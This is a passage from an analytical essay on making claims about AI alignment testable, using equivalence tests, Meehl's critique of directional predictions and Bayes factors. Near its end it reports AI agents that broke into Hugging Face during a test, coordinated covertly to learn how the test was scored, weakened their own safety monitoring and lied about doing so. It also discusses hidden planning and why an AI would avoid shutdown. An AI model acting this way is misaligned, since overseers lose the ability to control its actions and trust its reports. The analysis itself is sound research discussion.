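| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 3.9 million |

Scaling a published figure for a different case gives nearly the same answer. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes 176 people per group. Near a 50% success rate, a 10-point difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so detecting it takes 176 × (0.3/0.2)², or 396, people per group.

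The trials also have to be independent. Running 500 benchmark questions 78 times each produces 39,000 trials, but evaluators would learn little from them about how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. Many benchmarks have too few questions to establish a difference of 1 point, however much computing evaluators use.

### Refuting a size while the sign stays open

Suppose evaluators run about 3,070 independent trials each for A and B and find A ahead by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.5. This result counts heavily against the claim that A leads by at least 5 points. It doesn't count against the claim that A has some advantage, since every lead up to 3.5 points fits the data. It doesn't establish that claim either, because a tie and a small lead for B also fit.

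Researchers often mistakenly report such a result as "no difference". Lakens searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers had concluded this only because a test had failed to find an effect.

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the true difference were zero. To test a claim with a margin, we replace zero with the margin. In the example, the standard error is about 1.28 points, so the observed lead of 1 point falls 4 points, or 3.1 standard errors, short of the 5-point margin. If A really led by 5 points, a result this low would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

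That one-sided test is enough to reject a claim of "at least 5 points". An equivalence test adds a second test in the other direction. The observed lead is 6 points above −5, or 4.7 standard errors, so the second test rejects a lead of 5 points or more for B. When both tests reject, we can conclude that the two rates differ by less than 5 points either way, which is as close as a statistical test can come to showing that they are equal.

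The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a family of such tests that differ only in which values the data have to reject.

| Test, with a margin of 5 points | Leads for A that the data must reject | Conclusion if they do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferiority | 5 or more | A leads by less than 5, if at all | Passed |
| Non-inferiority | −5 or less | A is not behind by as much as 5 | Passed |
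| Equivalence | 5 or more, and −5 or less | A and B are practically equal | Passed |
| Minimum effect | 5 or less | A leads by more than 5 | Failed |

Two one-sided tests at the 5% level correspond to a 90% interval, which in the example runs from −1.1 to 3.1, well inside the range from −5 to 5. If the margin had been 3 points, the interval would have extended slightly above the range, and the test would have narrowly failed to refute a claimed lead of at least 3 points.

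Data can also establish a direction and refute a size at the same time. In an example from the chapter, researchers tire people by having them carry heavy boxes and want to check that this doesn't alter their mood. They decide that a change of less than half a point on their mood scale is too small to matter. With 15 people in each group, mood is 0.32 points lower among the box carriers, but the result is inconclusive because the 90% interval, from −0.99 to 0.35, contains both zero and −0.5. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval shrinks to between −0.498 and −0.142. The researchers can now conclude that carrying boxes lowers mood, but by too little to matter. This result supports a prediction that mood would drop and refutes a prediction that it would drop by at least half a point.

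Adding a margin to a claim makes it harder to support. If A's true lead is 10 points, showing that it exceeds 5 takes four times as many trials as showing that it exceeds zero, because the gap to detect is 5 points instead of 10. If the true lead equals the margin, no amount of data will settle whether the lead exceeds it.

### Where the margin comes from

According to the same chapter, a directional prediction is "practically unfalsifiable" without a smallest effect of interest. Researchers rarely have the resources to rule out tiny effects, so whoever made the prediction can respond to every failed replication by saying that the effect must be slightly smaller than the study could detect.

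Sometimes a theory implies how large a difference must be, even though nobody has stated it. According to one theory, women's faces redden slightly during the fertile phase of their cycle because this signals health to men. Burriss and colleagues photographed 22 women and found that their skin did become redder, but not by enough for men to see with the naked eye. The change therefore couldn't work as a signal, and the theory failed even though it had predicted the right direction. Claims about AI can also imply a minimum difference. If someone argues that human overseers will lose control because deception will outpace detection, deception has to outpace detection by enough to cause that loss.

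The people affected by a change can also supply the margin. Depression researchers asked patients whether they felt better, and the answers suggested that a 17.5% fall in the score on a standard questionnaire was a meaningful improvement. Evaluators could similarly ask a company how many more instances of bad conduct would make it stop using a model.

If the claimant refuses to name a margin, an opponent can try to infer one from the evidence the claimant relied on. Lakens gives the example of a study that found that people exposed to organic food judged moral wrongs more harshly. The researchers who repeated it set their margin at the effect size the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, reasoning that the first team could hardly have detected anything smaller. The margin was 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. The two groups in the replication differed by 0.03 points, and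 the data ruled out effects as large as the margin.

Comparing the new result directly with the old one often can't show that they conflict. *Why most of psychology is statistically unfalsifiable* points out that the original study's sample size limits anyone's power to show that a replication contradicts it. For example, if the original found a 10-point difference from 100 trials per side, near a 50% success rate, its standard error was about 7 points. Even a replication with no sampling error that found no difference would be only 1.4 standard errors away. Stating a margin at the outset avoids this problem because the replication can then be compared with a fixed number.

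When neither theory nor practical considerations suggest a threshold, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to detect. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.4 standard deviations. This threshold reflects what the study can show, but has no bearing on the theory. If evaluators with a small budget choose a margin of 20 points for that reason, ruling out a difference that large still leaves plenty of room for smaller differences that matter.

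### Why a correct direction proves little

Directional claims are easy to confirm as well as hard to refute, and the psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that better research makes them even easier to confirm. A physical theory typically predicts a number. As instruments improve, the range of results consistent with that number shrinks, and a false theory is more likely to be caught. A psychological theory typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups of people are hardly ever exactly equal in anything, so a precise enough study will almost always find a difference, and half the time it will be in the predicted direction even if the theory is worthless.

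Meehl imagined drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another, and pairing them at random. With perfect measurement, half of these absurd pairings would "confirm" the theory. He compared this to a meteorologist who correctly predicts rain on April 17 in a place where it rains on half the days that month.

More than twenty years later, Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, described a study he and David Lykken had done of questionnaires from 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors. The questions covered topics such as birth order, religion, leisure activities and career plans. Of the 990 possible pairs among 45 variables, 92% were significantly related, and the typical variable was related to 41 of the other 44. For example, Lutherans of different synods differed in how many belonged to school clubs and how many played an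 instrument. These differences were not flukes, and each presumably had some complicated explanation. Meehl called this background of real but uninteresting relationships the crud factor.

He then calculated how often a worthless theory would succeed in an ordinary study. Suppose the average correlation between variables in some field is 0.30, and researchers compare 37 people from the top half of the population on one variable with 37 from the bottom half. The expected difference between the groups on the other variable is about half a standard deviation, and the researchers have a 64% chance of detecting it. A worthless theory predicts the right direction half the time, so it succeeds in about 32% of studies. Readers who see a 5% significance level tend to think it would succeed in only 5%.

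In 1967 Meehl thought this argument held for experiments in general, though with smaller differences. In 1990 he restricted it to observational studies and to experiments whose conclusion depends on how a treatment interacts with traits people already had. Most comparisons between AI models are observational. A new model differs from its predecessor in size, data, training methods and much else, so the two are unlikely to get exactly the same score on any test. A capability test and an alignment test, written by different people for different purposes, are even less likely to show the same gain. One will show a larger gain than the other, and a guess about which has an even chance of being right. This problem is much smaller in an experiment that randomly assigns a new method to some copies of a model.

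Meehl also proposed a way to score how much a prediction risked. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, explains the calculation. One first decides which values were plausible before the theory came along, a range that Meehl called the Spielraum (German for leeway). The score is then

(1 − miss / range) × (1 − permitted width / range),

where the miss is the distance from the result to the nearest value that the theory permits. A theory does well by permitting little and landing close. A directional prediction permits half of a range that is symmetric around zero, so it can never score more than 0.5.

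Suppose that before the test any lead from −50 to 50 points was plausible, and that A turns out to lead by 4 points.

| Prediction | Permitted width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leads | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A leads by at least 5 points | 45 | 1 | 0.54 |
| A leads by 5 to 15 points | 10 | 1 | 0.89 |

Only the first prediction, "A leads", was correct, yet it has the lowest score because it could have come from a coin toss. Someone who says "5 to 15" and sees a 4 evidently knew something. The table also shows that a lower limit alone does little to make a prediction risky. "At least 5 points" is much easier to refute than "A leads", but it still permits nearly half of the plausible outcomes, so its success would be only slightly more impressive. A prediction also needs an upper limit to earn much credit.

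The score depends on the range of leads considered plausible, and people can disagree about that range. If only leads between −20 and 20 points were plausible, the third prediction would score 0.73 instead of 0.89. A directional prediction can still score at most 0.5 as long as the range is symmetric around zero.

*Appraising and Amending Theories*, another of Meehl's papers from 1990, argues that scientists may reasonably blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction if the theory has what he called "money in the bank". According to an online summary with the same title (2025), a theory builds up this credit by predicting things that would otherwise be very unlikely. A theory that has only predicted directions has little of it, so its defenders have less right to blame the benchmark when a prediction fails.

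### At most a factor of 2

One can calculate exactly how little a correct direction is worth. By Bayes' theorem, a result changes the odds between two hypotheses as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(result | first hypothesis) / P(result | second hypothesis).

Suppose a theory predicts that A will be ahead of B, while a second hypothesis gives each an even chance. If A turns out to be ahead, that result had a probability of at most 1 under the theory and 1/2 under the second hypothesis, so the ratio is at most 2. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now favour the theory by at most 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%.

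More data about the sign cannot raise this factor above 2, the value it reaches when the sign is known with certainty. Noise lowers it. If the theory is true but the test would show A ahead only 80% of the time, the factor is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Predicting a size can give a much larger factor. If the theory predicts that A will lead by 5 to 15 points and the open hypothesis gives equal probability to every lead from −50 to 50, a lead of 10 points favours the theory by a factor of 10.

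The limit of 2 assumes that people thought either sign equally likely. If everyone expected A to be ahead with a probability of 90%, a correct prediction that A is ahead is worth a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If everyone gave A a 10% chance, it is worth up to 10. A correct directional prediction is much better evidence when it goes against common opinion than when it agrees, so it helps to record what people expected before the test.

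How much a result supports a directional claim also depends on the alternative. A clear result can be decisive against a rival theory that predicts the opposite sign, because the result had a probability near zero under that theory. Yudkowsky and Millidge predict opposite signs for the comparison between capabilities and alignment, so a clear result on a test that both accepted would strongly favor one over the other. It would be much weaker evidence for favoring the winner over someone who guessed the sign without a theory.

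### What can be said for directional claims

A failed prediction of direction weakens a theory far more than a successful one strengthens it. If the theory implied that A would be ahead, and B is clearly ahead, the ratio above is close to zero. Clear reversals are also not hard to detect. If B's true lead is 10 points, the 390 trials per side have an 80% chance of producing a significant difference in B's favour. A forecaster who says "A exceeds B" therefore takes a real risk if differences in the field tend to be large.

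For some purposes, the direction is enough. Meehl accepted ordinary significance tests for choosing between two fertilizers or two medicines, because the aim there is to decide which one to use rather than to test a theory. A developer choosing between two training methods of equal cost is in the same position. If the methods are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

A young theory may not support a prediction more precise than a direction. Meehl conceded in 1967 that he didn't see how psychologists could escape the problem without "unrealistic attempts" to build quantitative theories too early. Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, report that psychologists who tried to test their hypotheses more rigorously began to realize that they might not be ready to test hypotheses. The same could be true of anyone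 theorizing about how AI systems generalize. Suppose such a person is pressed for a margin and says "5 points" because it is a round number. If the lead turns out to be 3 points, they lose the bet, but the result doesn't count against the theory, because the theory never implied 5 points.

I think this is the best argument on the directional side, but it doesn't excuse a theorist from naming any margin at all.

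A theorist whose theory implies only a direction can still say what size of difference would be too small to interest them. In *Rationality in Psychological Research*, Serlin and Lapsley replied to Meehl with what they called the good-enough principle. A margin chosen in this spirit reflects what the theorist cares about, and a result below it shows that the effect is unimportant, whether or not the theory is true.

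Many directional predictions together also rule out more than a single one does. One sign has an even chance of being right by luck, but ten independent signs can form 1,024 (2¹⁰) patterns, and a theory that predicts all ten permits only one of them. If all ten are right, the result favours the theory over chance by a factor of up to 1,024, compared with up to 2 for a single sign. A theory can also get one or two signs wrong and still do better than random guessing usually would. Guessing gets at least nine of ten right in 11 of the 1,024 patterns, or about 1% of the time, and at least eight right in 56 of them, or about 5%. The number of misses allowed has to be fixed beforehand, like any other margin.

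Lykken suggested in 1968 that researchers test several of a theory's predictions at once. *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox* traces the paradox to psychological theories that predict only directions and to psychologists' use of significance tests to test them. Predicting only directions is less of a problem when several predictions are tested together, because the theory then has to get a whole pattern right.

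Ten correct directional predictions are much stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. If one model follows instructions better than another, it may score higher on ten benchmarks for that reason alone, and predicting all ten directions correctly would then be little more evidence than predicting one. A correct prediction of which six of ten scores will rise and which four will fall is more convincing, because a new model that was better at everything would not produce that pattern.

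### Models that contain only signs

Economists have dealt with this situation for a long time, since they often know which way a cause pushes but not how hard. In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), Paul Samuelson asked what such knowledge allows one to predict. A market shows how it works. Let demand shift by *d* and supply by *s*, meaning the changes in the quantities that people would buy and sell if the price stayed the same. If each unit of price lowers demand by *α* and raises supply by *β*, then

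change in price = (*d* − *s*) / (*α* + *β*),

change in quantity = (*βd* + *αs*) / (*α* + *β*).

Suppose incomes rise, so *d* is positive while *s* is zero. Price and quantity must both go up, whatever the sizes of *α*, *β* and *d*. An economist who knows only the signs can predict both increases, and a fall in either would count against the model. But if supply increases at the same time, only the change in quantity has a definite sign. The price rises if *d* is larger than *s* and falls if it is smaller, so an economist who knows only the signs can't predict which will happen.

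Samuelson doubted that signs would often be enough for a definite prediction, because a model with more variables has many more effects to add up, and they seldom all point the same way. He got further by also assuming that markets are stable, meaning they return to balance after a disturbance. Kelvin Lancaster and others later worked out which arrangements of signs lead to definite predictions, and these turned out to be quite restrictive.

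Andrew Buck and George Lady observed in *Falsifying economic models* (2005) that a model can rule out certain combinations of signs even when it doesn't determine any single one. Suppose an economist says only that demand shifted in the market above, without saying in which direction. Neither the price nor the quantity has a predicted sign, but both must move the same way, so two of the four possible combinations are excluded. If the price rose while the quantity fell, something other than demand must have shifted. Observing a permitted combination is as much evidence as one correct sign, a factor of 2, and observing ten of them in independent markets provides a factor of up to 1,024.

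Suppose someone holds that a single pressure in AI training raises capability and erodes alignment, but can't say whether developers will apply more or less of it next year. The theory then doesn't predict whether either score will rise or fall, but on its own it rules out both rising together. However, developers also work on alignment directly, which acts like a shift in supply in the market example, so both scores can rise without contradicting the theory. Testing it would require holding the direct work on alignment fixed while varying the pressure.

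## Claims that hold only later or only under a condition

A margin does little to make a prediction testable if the prediction doesn't say when to measure it. Suppose someone predicts that alignment will eventually fall at least 10 points behind capability. If the two are still level in 2040, the prediction hasn't failed, because the gap could still appear later.

### What the qualifying words add

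| Phrase | What it adds to "A exceeds B" | What stops counting against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "becomes" | A change, from not exceeding to exceeding | B being ahead today |
| "eventually" | Some date, left open | B being ahead on any date so far |
| "by default" | The absence of special effort | B being ahead where someone made an effort |
| "once capabilities start to generalize far" | A trigger | Anything that happens before the trigger |

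The word "becomes" would also make the claim false if deception had always been easier than detection, although there would be just as much to worry about.

The meaning of "by default" changes as standard practice changes. Training on human ratings of a model's answers was experimental before it became routine, so a claim about what happens by default may or may not include it. Anyone making such a claim should list which methods count as special effort.

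A claim that starts with "once" is conditional, so it can't be meaningfully right or wrong until its condition holds. Yudkowsky's claim about capabilities and alignment has this form.

A later date and a condition often appear in the same claim. In *A Bear Case* (2025), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis expected that someone would find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would die less than a year later. That year starts only when the new approach is found, which has no firm date.

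### Why no finite record is enough

Genin and Kelly's theorem about open claims deals with noisy data, but they also treat a simpler case in which every observation is certain. For example, an observer might read an endless string of ones and zeros one digit at a time, where 1 stands for a generation of models in which A is ahead of B and 0 for a generation in which it isn't. After ten generations the observer knows ten digits and nothing about the rest. Without noise, a claim is verifiable if some finite stretch of digits proves it whenever it is true, and refutable if some finite stretch disproves it whenever it is false.

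| Claim | Verifiable | Refutable |
|---|---|---|
| A will be ahead at least once | Yes | No |
| A is ahead in every generation | No | Yes |
| From some generation on, A stays ahead | No | No |
| From generation 5 on, A stays ahead | No | Yes |
| A is ahead in generations 5 to 8 | Yes | Yes |

No finite number of digits can prove or disprove the third claim. If the first ten digits are ones, the rest could still alternate forever, and A wouldn't stay ahead. The claim could also still be true after ten zeros, because every later digit could be a one.

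Genin and Kelly also define a weaker kind of success, limiting verifiability. A method may revise its answer and need not indicate when the answer is final. If the claim is true, the method must settle on a correct answer after finitely many revisions. If the claim is false, the method must never settle on the claim. Their Theorem 1.2 shows that the claims with such a method are the countable unions of "locally closed" sets, each of which is the intersection of an open set and a closed one. For strings of digits, these are the claims equivalent to saying that at least one claim on a list of refutable claims is true.

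"From some generation on, A stays ahead" fits this description. The list is "A is ahead from generation 1 on", "A is ahead from generation 2 on", and so forth, and a single zero at or after an item's starting generation refutes that item. The method is to conjecture that A is ahead for good after the latest zero. Each new zero forces a new conjecture. If the claim is true, the zeros eventually stop, and from then on the conjecture is correct and doesn't change. But an observer can't know whether the latest zero is the last.

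The opposite claim, that A never gets ahead for good, can't be learned even in this weak sense. If some method could learn it, we could feed that method zeros until it concluded that A never gets ahead for good, then ones until it withdrew the conclusion. It would have to withdraw it at some point, because the conclusion would be false if the ones continued forever. We could then repeat these two steps endlessly. The resulting string would contain infinitely many zeros, so A would never get ahead for good, yet the method would withdraw the correct answer infinitely often. Someone who expects A to pull away eventually can therefore use a method that is sure to arrive at the truth if they are right, but no such method exists for someone who expects the opposite.

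AI developers won't release infinitely many generations of models. The endless string represents a record whose end nobody can foresee, and anyone arguing today about what will "eventually" happen is in that position.

### Deadlines and triggers

In the table, naming the generation from which A stays ahead makes the claim refutable, and naming an end as well makes it verifiable. A theorist whose theory doesn't imply any date can still spread probability over several dates. Suppose they give a 20% chance that alignment falls behind by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2035, while a rival says it will never happen. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the theorist gave that outcome a 50% chance and the rival gave it 100%, so the odds shift by a factor of 2 in the rival's favour. If it still hasn't happened by the end of 2035, the total factor is 5. A theorist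 who announces a new date whenever the old one passes avoids this loss, so anyone comparing the two views should use the original probabilities.

A claim can be tied to a triggering event instead of a date. Someone may believe that alignment will fail once AI can work alone for a month, but have no idea which year that will be. Such a claim is testable only if people can recognize the trigger without looking at the outcome, and if it includes a deadline for the outcome, counted from the trigger. One example is "Within a year of the first model completing half of a fixed set of month-long tasks, in fields its developer did not train it on, evaluators will find that its rate of good conduct is at least 10 percentage points lower on those tasks than on familiar ones." One team can check whether the model completed the tasks before another team evaluates its conduct.

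A good trigger for "general intelligence" is hard to find. One proposal is to invent a board game about as complex as chess, explain it to an AI in words, and see whether the AI plays as well as a person who is also new to it. But someone would have to decide how different the game must be from every game in the training data.

A claim goes untested if its trigger never occurs, so the belief that the trigger will occur needs its own deadline. If everyone dies within a year of the new approach, as Ruthenis predicts, nobody will be left to record that the prediction was right. If the year passes uneventfully, people will see that it failed, though its defenders could still say that someone had intervened, since it was only about what happens by default.

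### When the trigger is the outcome in disguise

Suppose evaluators test the claim "once capabilities generalize far, alignment fails" by giving 20 models a set of unfamiliar tasks. Eight models do well, and three of those eight misbehave. If doing well on the tasks meets the claim's condition, the claim was wrong about five of the eight. A defender might say that those five only seemed to have general capabilities, since a truly general system would have pursued goals of its own. Then only the three models that misbehaved meet the condition, and the claim is right about all of them. But this defence makes misbehaviour part of the condition, so the claim becomes true by definition.

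A sincere argument can end up doing this. In December 2023 Ruthenis published *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that is broadly capable in the way people are. Ruthenis agreed with optimists that language models don't secretly plot against their users. The optimists concluded that AI is safer than people had feared, but Ruthenis concluded that language models are not on the way to AGI, because an AGI would be able to plot.

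That inference is valid. If every general intelligence can plot and language models can't, then language models aren't general intelligences. But anyone who concludes that a system isn't general because it doesn't plot can't use that system to test whether general systems plot. That test requires a way to recognize general systems that doesn't depend on whether they plot.

### Whether the present counts

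The post is part of a longer dispute about what evidence today's models can provide. Some critics of pessimism about AI say that a theory which allows anything to happen before the critical point should lose credibility relative to theories that predict the present. The pessimists reply that both sides expect much the same in the near term and disagree only about what comes later. Similarly, if two engineers disagree about whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne truck but both expect it to carry cars, a thousand safe crossings by car won't show which of them is right.

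A small calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose next year's models could turn out in five ways, and a pessimist whose theory allows anything gives each a probability of 20%. An optimist gives 60% to the outcome that then occurs. That result favours the optimist's theory by 3 to 1, and three such independent results would favour it by 27 to 1. But if both had given the outcome 60%, the result would favour neither theory.

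The dispute depends on what the pessimist means by saying that the theory makes no predictions about the present. They may mean that they forecast the near term by the same ordinary methods as everyone else, which doesn't weaken their position. Or they may mean that they have no idea what will happen, which puts them at a serious disadvantage against a rival who does. Asking them for probabilities in advance would show which they mean.

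Pessimism comes in several versions. Suppose that in one version the cause of the eventual failure is already at work in today's models, and in another it appears only at the critical point. Suppose also that each test has a 90% chance of finding good conduct if either the optimistic theory or the later-cause version is true, and a 50% chance if the present-cause version is true.

| Theory | Before any tests | After one good result | After five good results |
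|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment keeps working | 50% | 56.3% | 65.5% |
| It fails later, from a cause that appears later | 25% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| It fails later, from a cause already at work | 25% | 15.6% | 1.7% |

Good conduct counts against pessimism, lowering its probability from 50% to 34.5%. But that probability can never fall below a third, however many tests find good conduct, because the optimistic theory and the version of pessimism about later causes always predict the same results, so their odds stay at 2 to 1.

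The same applies to bad conduct. If the first test finds it, the probability of the version about present causes rises from 25% to 62.5%. The probability of the version about later causes falls to 12.5%, which is still half that of the optimistic theory. Someone who says that today's well-behaved models are no evidence about AGI therefore can't cite today's badly behaved models as support.

### A falsification condition from 2023

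When asked in the discussion under the post what would change their mind, Ruthenis described a scenario in which someone gives an AI an ordinary goal, such as writing a piece of analytical software, and the AI runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. The AI recognizes the problem rather than making up a solution, then solves it by building new concepts on top of other new concepts. The finished software works about as well as a human programmer's would.

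Ruthenis then made the condition stricter. AIs would have to do this often, with little tailoring by people, and in most fields, so that one would list the fields where they fail instead of those where they succeed. The system would also have to resemble the AI of the time and keep the safety guarantees of language models. Meeting all these conditions would be significant evidence against the model.

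The last requirement follows from the theory, though it may look like a way to avoid refutation. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* holds that the same limit constrains both what language models can do and how dangerous they can be. The theory therefore rules out a system that makes discoveries by itself and stays safe, so only such a system would be a counterexample. The requirement also isn't circular, because one can check whether a system makes discoveries without knowing whether it behaves safely.

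| Requirement | State in late 2026 | Wording in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Solves an unsolved mathematical problem | Met | |
| Meets the problem while pursuing another goal | Not shown by the best-known results | "On its own" |
| Builds layers of new concepts | Disputed | "Novel" |
| Does so often | Met in mathematics | |
| Needs little tailoring | Disputed | "Much" tailoring |
| Works in most fields | Disputed | What counts as a field |
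| Resembles the AI of 2023 | Met, on Ruthenis's later usage | "Relevantly similar" |
| Keeps the safety guarantees | Disputed | "Safety guarantees" |

AI has solved open problems. In March 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked on a problem for several weeks before learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. In August, Willison (2026) reported that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra had solved ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem.

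These are too many to be isolated cases. Outside mathematics, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a surge in reports of software vulnerabilities in 2026, though AI received credit for most of the extra reports only in some projects, such as cURL and OpenSSL. Finding a vulnerability doesn't usually require new theory, so this surge is weaker evidence for Ruthenis's condition than the proofs are.

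In all three mathematical cases, someone gave the AI a problem that people already knew about. Ruthenis wanted the AI to come across the problem on its own, as an obstacle to something else. An agent that works on software for days may well do this unnoticed, because lemmas inside programs don't get news coverage. The requirement may therefore have been met in ways that are hard to document.

The word "novel" is harder to apply. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, recent AI proofs show how well models can combine ideas from different areas of mathematics. Whether a new combination counts as a new concept is a matter of taste, and Ruthenis had worried in advance about results that merely apply existing theory in another field. The Jacobian result seems different, but a counterexample can be short and easy to check without containing layers of new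 concepts.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* points out that outsiders don't know how often OpenAI rewrote its prompt for one of its results, or whether it specialized the model, so they can't judge how much tailoring was involved. The mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 to produce the same discovery, so a specially trained model is less needed to explain it. Willison notes that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. First Proof, a challenge described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, so anyone could count the failures.

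Across fields, AI's successes are concentrated where people can check an answer. In METR's tests, models did worse on work that depends on judgment. The list of successes is long if a field is something like "mathematics" or "software", but so is the list of failures if designing a useful experiment also counts as a field.

Whether today's systems resemble those of 2023 depends on how strict the standard for resemblance is. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even an AGI from a "new paradigm" would very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. If sharing those features is enough, almost any system would qualify. Under a stricter standard, one could object that developers now train language models far more heavily by reinforcement learning. But Ruthenis, who proposed the theory, listed reinforcement learning on language models under the current paradigm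 in *A Bear Case*, and so can't consistently raise that objection.

The safety record is bad. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it.

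The post's safety guarantee was that language models, however large, would not develop agency or end the world by accident. It made an exception for harm by people who misuse AI, but that doesn't cover the break-in. Hundreds of agents have violated the guarantee if it means that models won't pursue unwanted aims by their own plans, but not if it means only that no model will plot to take over the world.

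A defender who chooses the broader reading can say that the condition isn't met, because the systems that make discoveries aren't safe. But if those systems are language models of the kind the post described, the post was wrong that such models are safe at any size. If they have become something else, then methods already known in early 2025 led there, and *A Bear Case* had predicted that they wouldn't. A better defence is that the proofs only recombined old ideas and the misconduct served the task at hand, so neither limit has been crossed. That position is consistent, but the defender now has to explain away a good deal of evidence about both the proofs and the misconduct.

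So the condition as a whole remains unmet, or at least undecided. This supports the theory only weakly, because long lists are hard to complete. Suppose the theory is false and each of the eight requirements has an independent 90% chance of being met beyond dispute by now. The chance that all eight are met is then 0.9⁸, or 43%, which leaves a 57% chance that the list is incomplete. If the theory were true, that chance would be at most 100%, so an incomplete list favours the theory by a factor of at most 1.75.

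The individual results can count against it more directly. *A Bear Case* predicted that reports of AI systems innovating by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Computer-checked proofs aren't misleading about whether the theorem is true, but they could still be cherry-picked if the number of failures isn't reported. Ruthenis also wrote in the essay that its other predictions might not hold if AI "solved" mathematics. The essay doesn't define solving mathematics, so someone could use this exception to excuse a failed forecast as easily as to announce one. The essay also predicted that rival views would lose their plausibility by the end of 2025. That deadline has been more useful than the exception because everyone can agree that it has passed.

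### Testing the mechanism now

The two engineers can gather evidence before the truck arrives by measuring how far the bridge bends under a car, since a theory of why it will collapse at 40 tonnes usually implies something about how it bends at two. Claims about future AI also depend on mechanisms, and some of those mechanisms should have observable effects in existing systems.

One reader of *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* objected that AI agents might become able to replace human researchers while remaining unable to do any serious planning within a forward pass (one run of a language model's network, which produces one token). The agents would then plan in written text, where people could read it, and secret plotting would be much harder. The reader gave this a probability of about 15%, and a second reader thought it much more likely.

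Evaluators can test this today by giving successive generations of models problems that take two, four or eight steps of planning, and letting them write out their reasoning in half of the trials. If newer models manage longer plans only when they can write, capability is growing without hidden planning, which counts against the idea that the limits on capability and danger are the same. If they improve just as much without writing, that supports the idea. The test depends on the written text showing the planning that matters, so evaluators would also have to check whether changing the text changes what the model does.

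The same reader suggested experiments with "model organisms", which are models in which researchers create a suspected flaw so they can study it. To test a theory that a certain kind of training produces hidden aims, researchers can train small models that way and look for such aims. Ruthenis conceded that the post's title may have been inaccurate, but maintained that extrapolating from the limits of today's models to AGI is a bold step.

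The post also relies heavily on human beings, who are existing systems too, to infer what an AGI would be like. People's ability to deceive and manipulate others supposedly grows fast with their general intelligence, and psychologists can measure whether it does. If clever people turned out to be hardly better at deception than others, the argument would lose one of its supports, whatever happened to AI.

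Such tests work only if the mechanism is the same before and after the critical point. Steel can bend evenly up to a certain load and then buckle, and measurements under a car won't reveal that load unless the engineers know how buckling works. A theorist who says that the mechanism starts only at the critical point therefore needs to explain why it starts there, and that explanation may have consequences that someone can check sooner.

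## Testing "capabilities generalize further than alignment"

Yudkowsky explains why his claim should be true, and parts of his explanation concern AI systems that people can study now.

### Why capabilities might reach further

The argument, which Byrnes quotes at length, is that feedback from the world corrects a system's beliefs but not its goals. If a system believes something false, its predictions fail, and training then changes whatever produced them. This works even if nobody knows the right answer, because the predictions are tested against the world. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". But a system's goal may match its trainers' goal in every case they test and differ everywhere else, without making any of the system's predictions or plans fail.

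Soares compares capability to a well that many kinds of training push a system into. Learning to play games and learning to run a laboratory both teach a system to form accurate beliefs and make plans that work. But these skills don't determine the system's goals, and Soares argues that no second well draws those goals toward its developers' goals. Soares also expects greater skill to undo some earlier training. A system can't finish its task if it is switched off, so almost any task gives a good planner a reason to avoid shutdown, and that reason competes with a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

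In August 2026 Bushnaq, who studies the internal workings of AI models, developed the argument in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*. One reason it gives is that general skill is a broad target, so careless training can still produce it. If developers mistakenly train a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model learns less about the weather but still learns a lot. But if raters reward agreeable answers slightly more than sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable. A model with exactly the values its developers wanted would score worse in such training, because it would miss some of the points given for flattery.

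Another reason is that capable systems repair their own mistakes. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. Eventually, a bridge it designs will fail in a simulated storm, and the model will look for the error. Suppose instead that a model has learned to value niceness, mixed with a desire to make people depend on the model. If the model notices that desire, it can judge the desire only by its current values, which include the desire itself. It might drop the desire, keep it, or drop the niceness.

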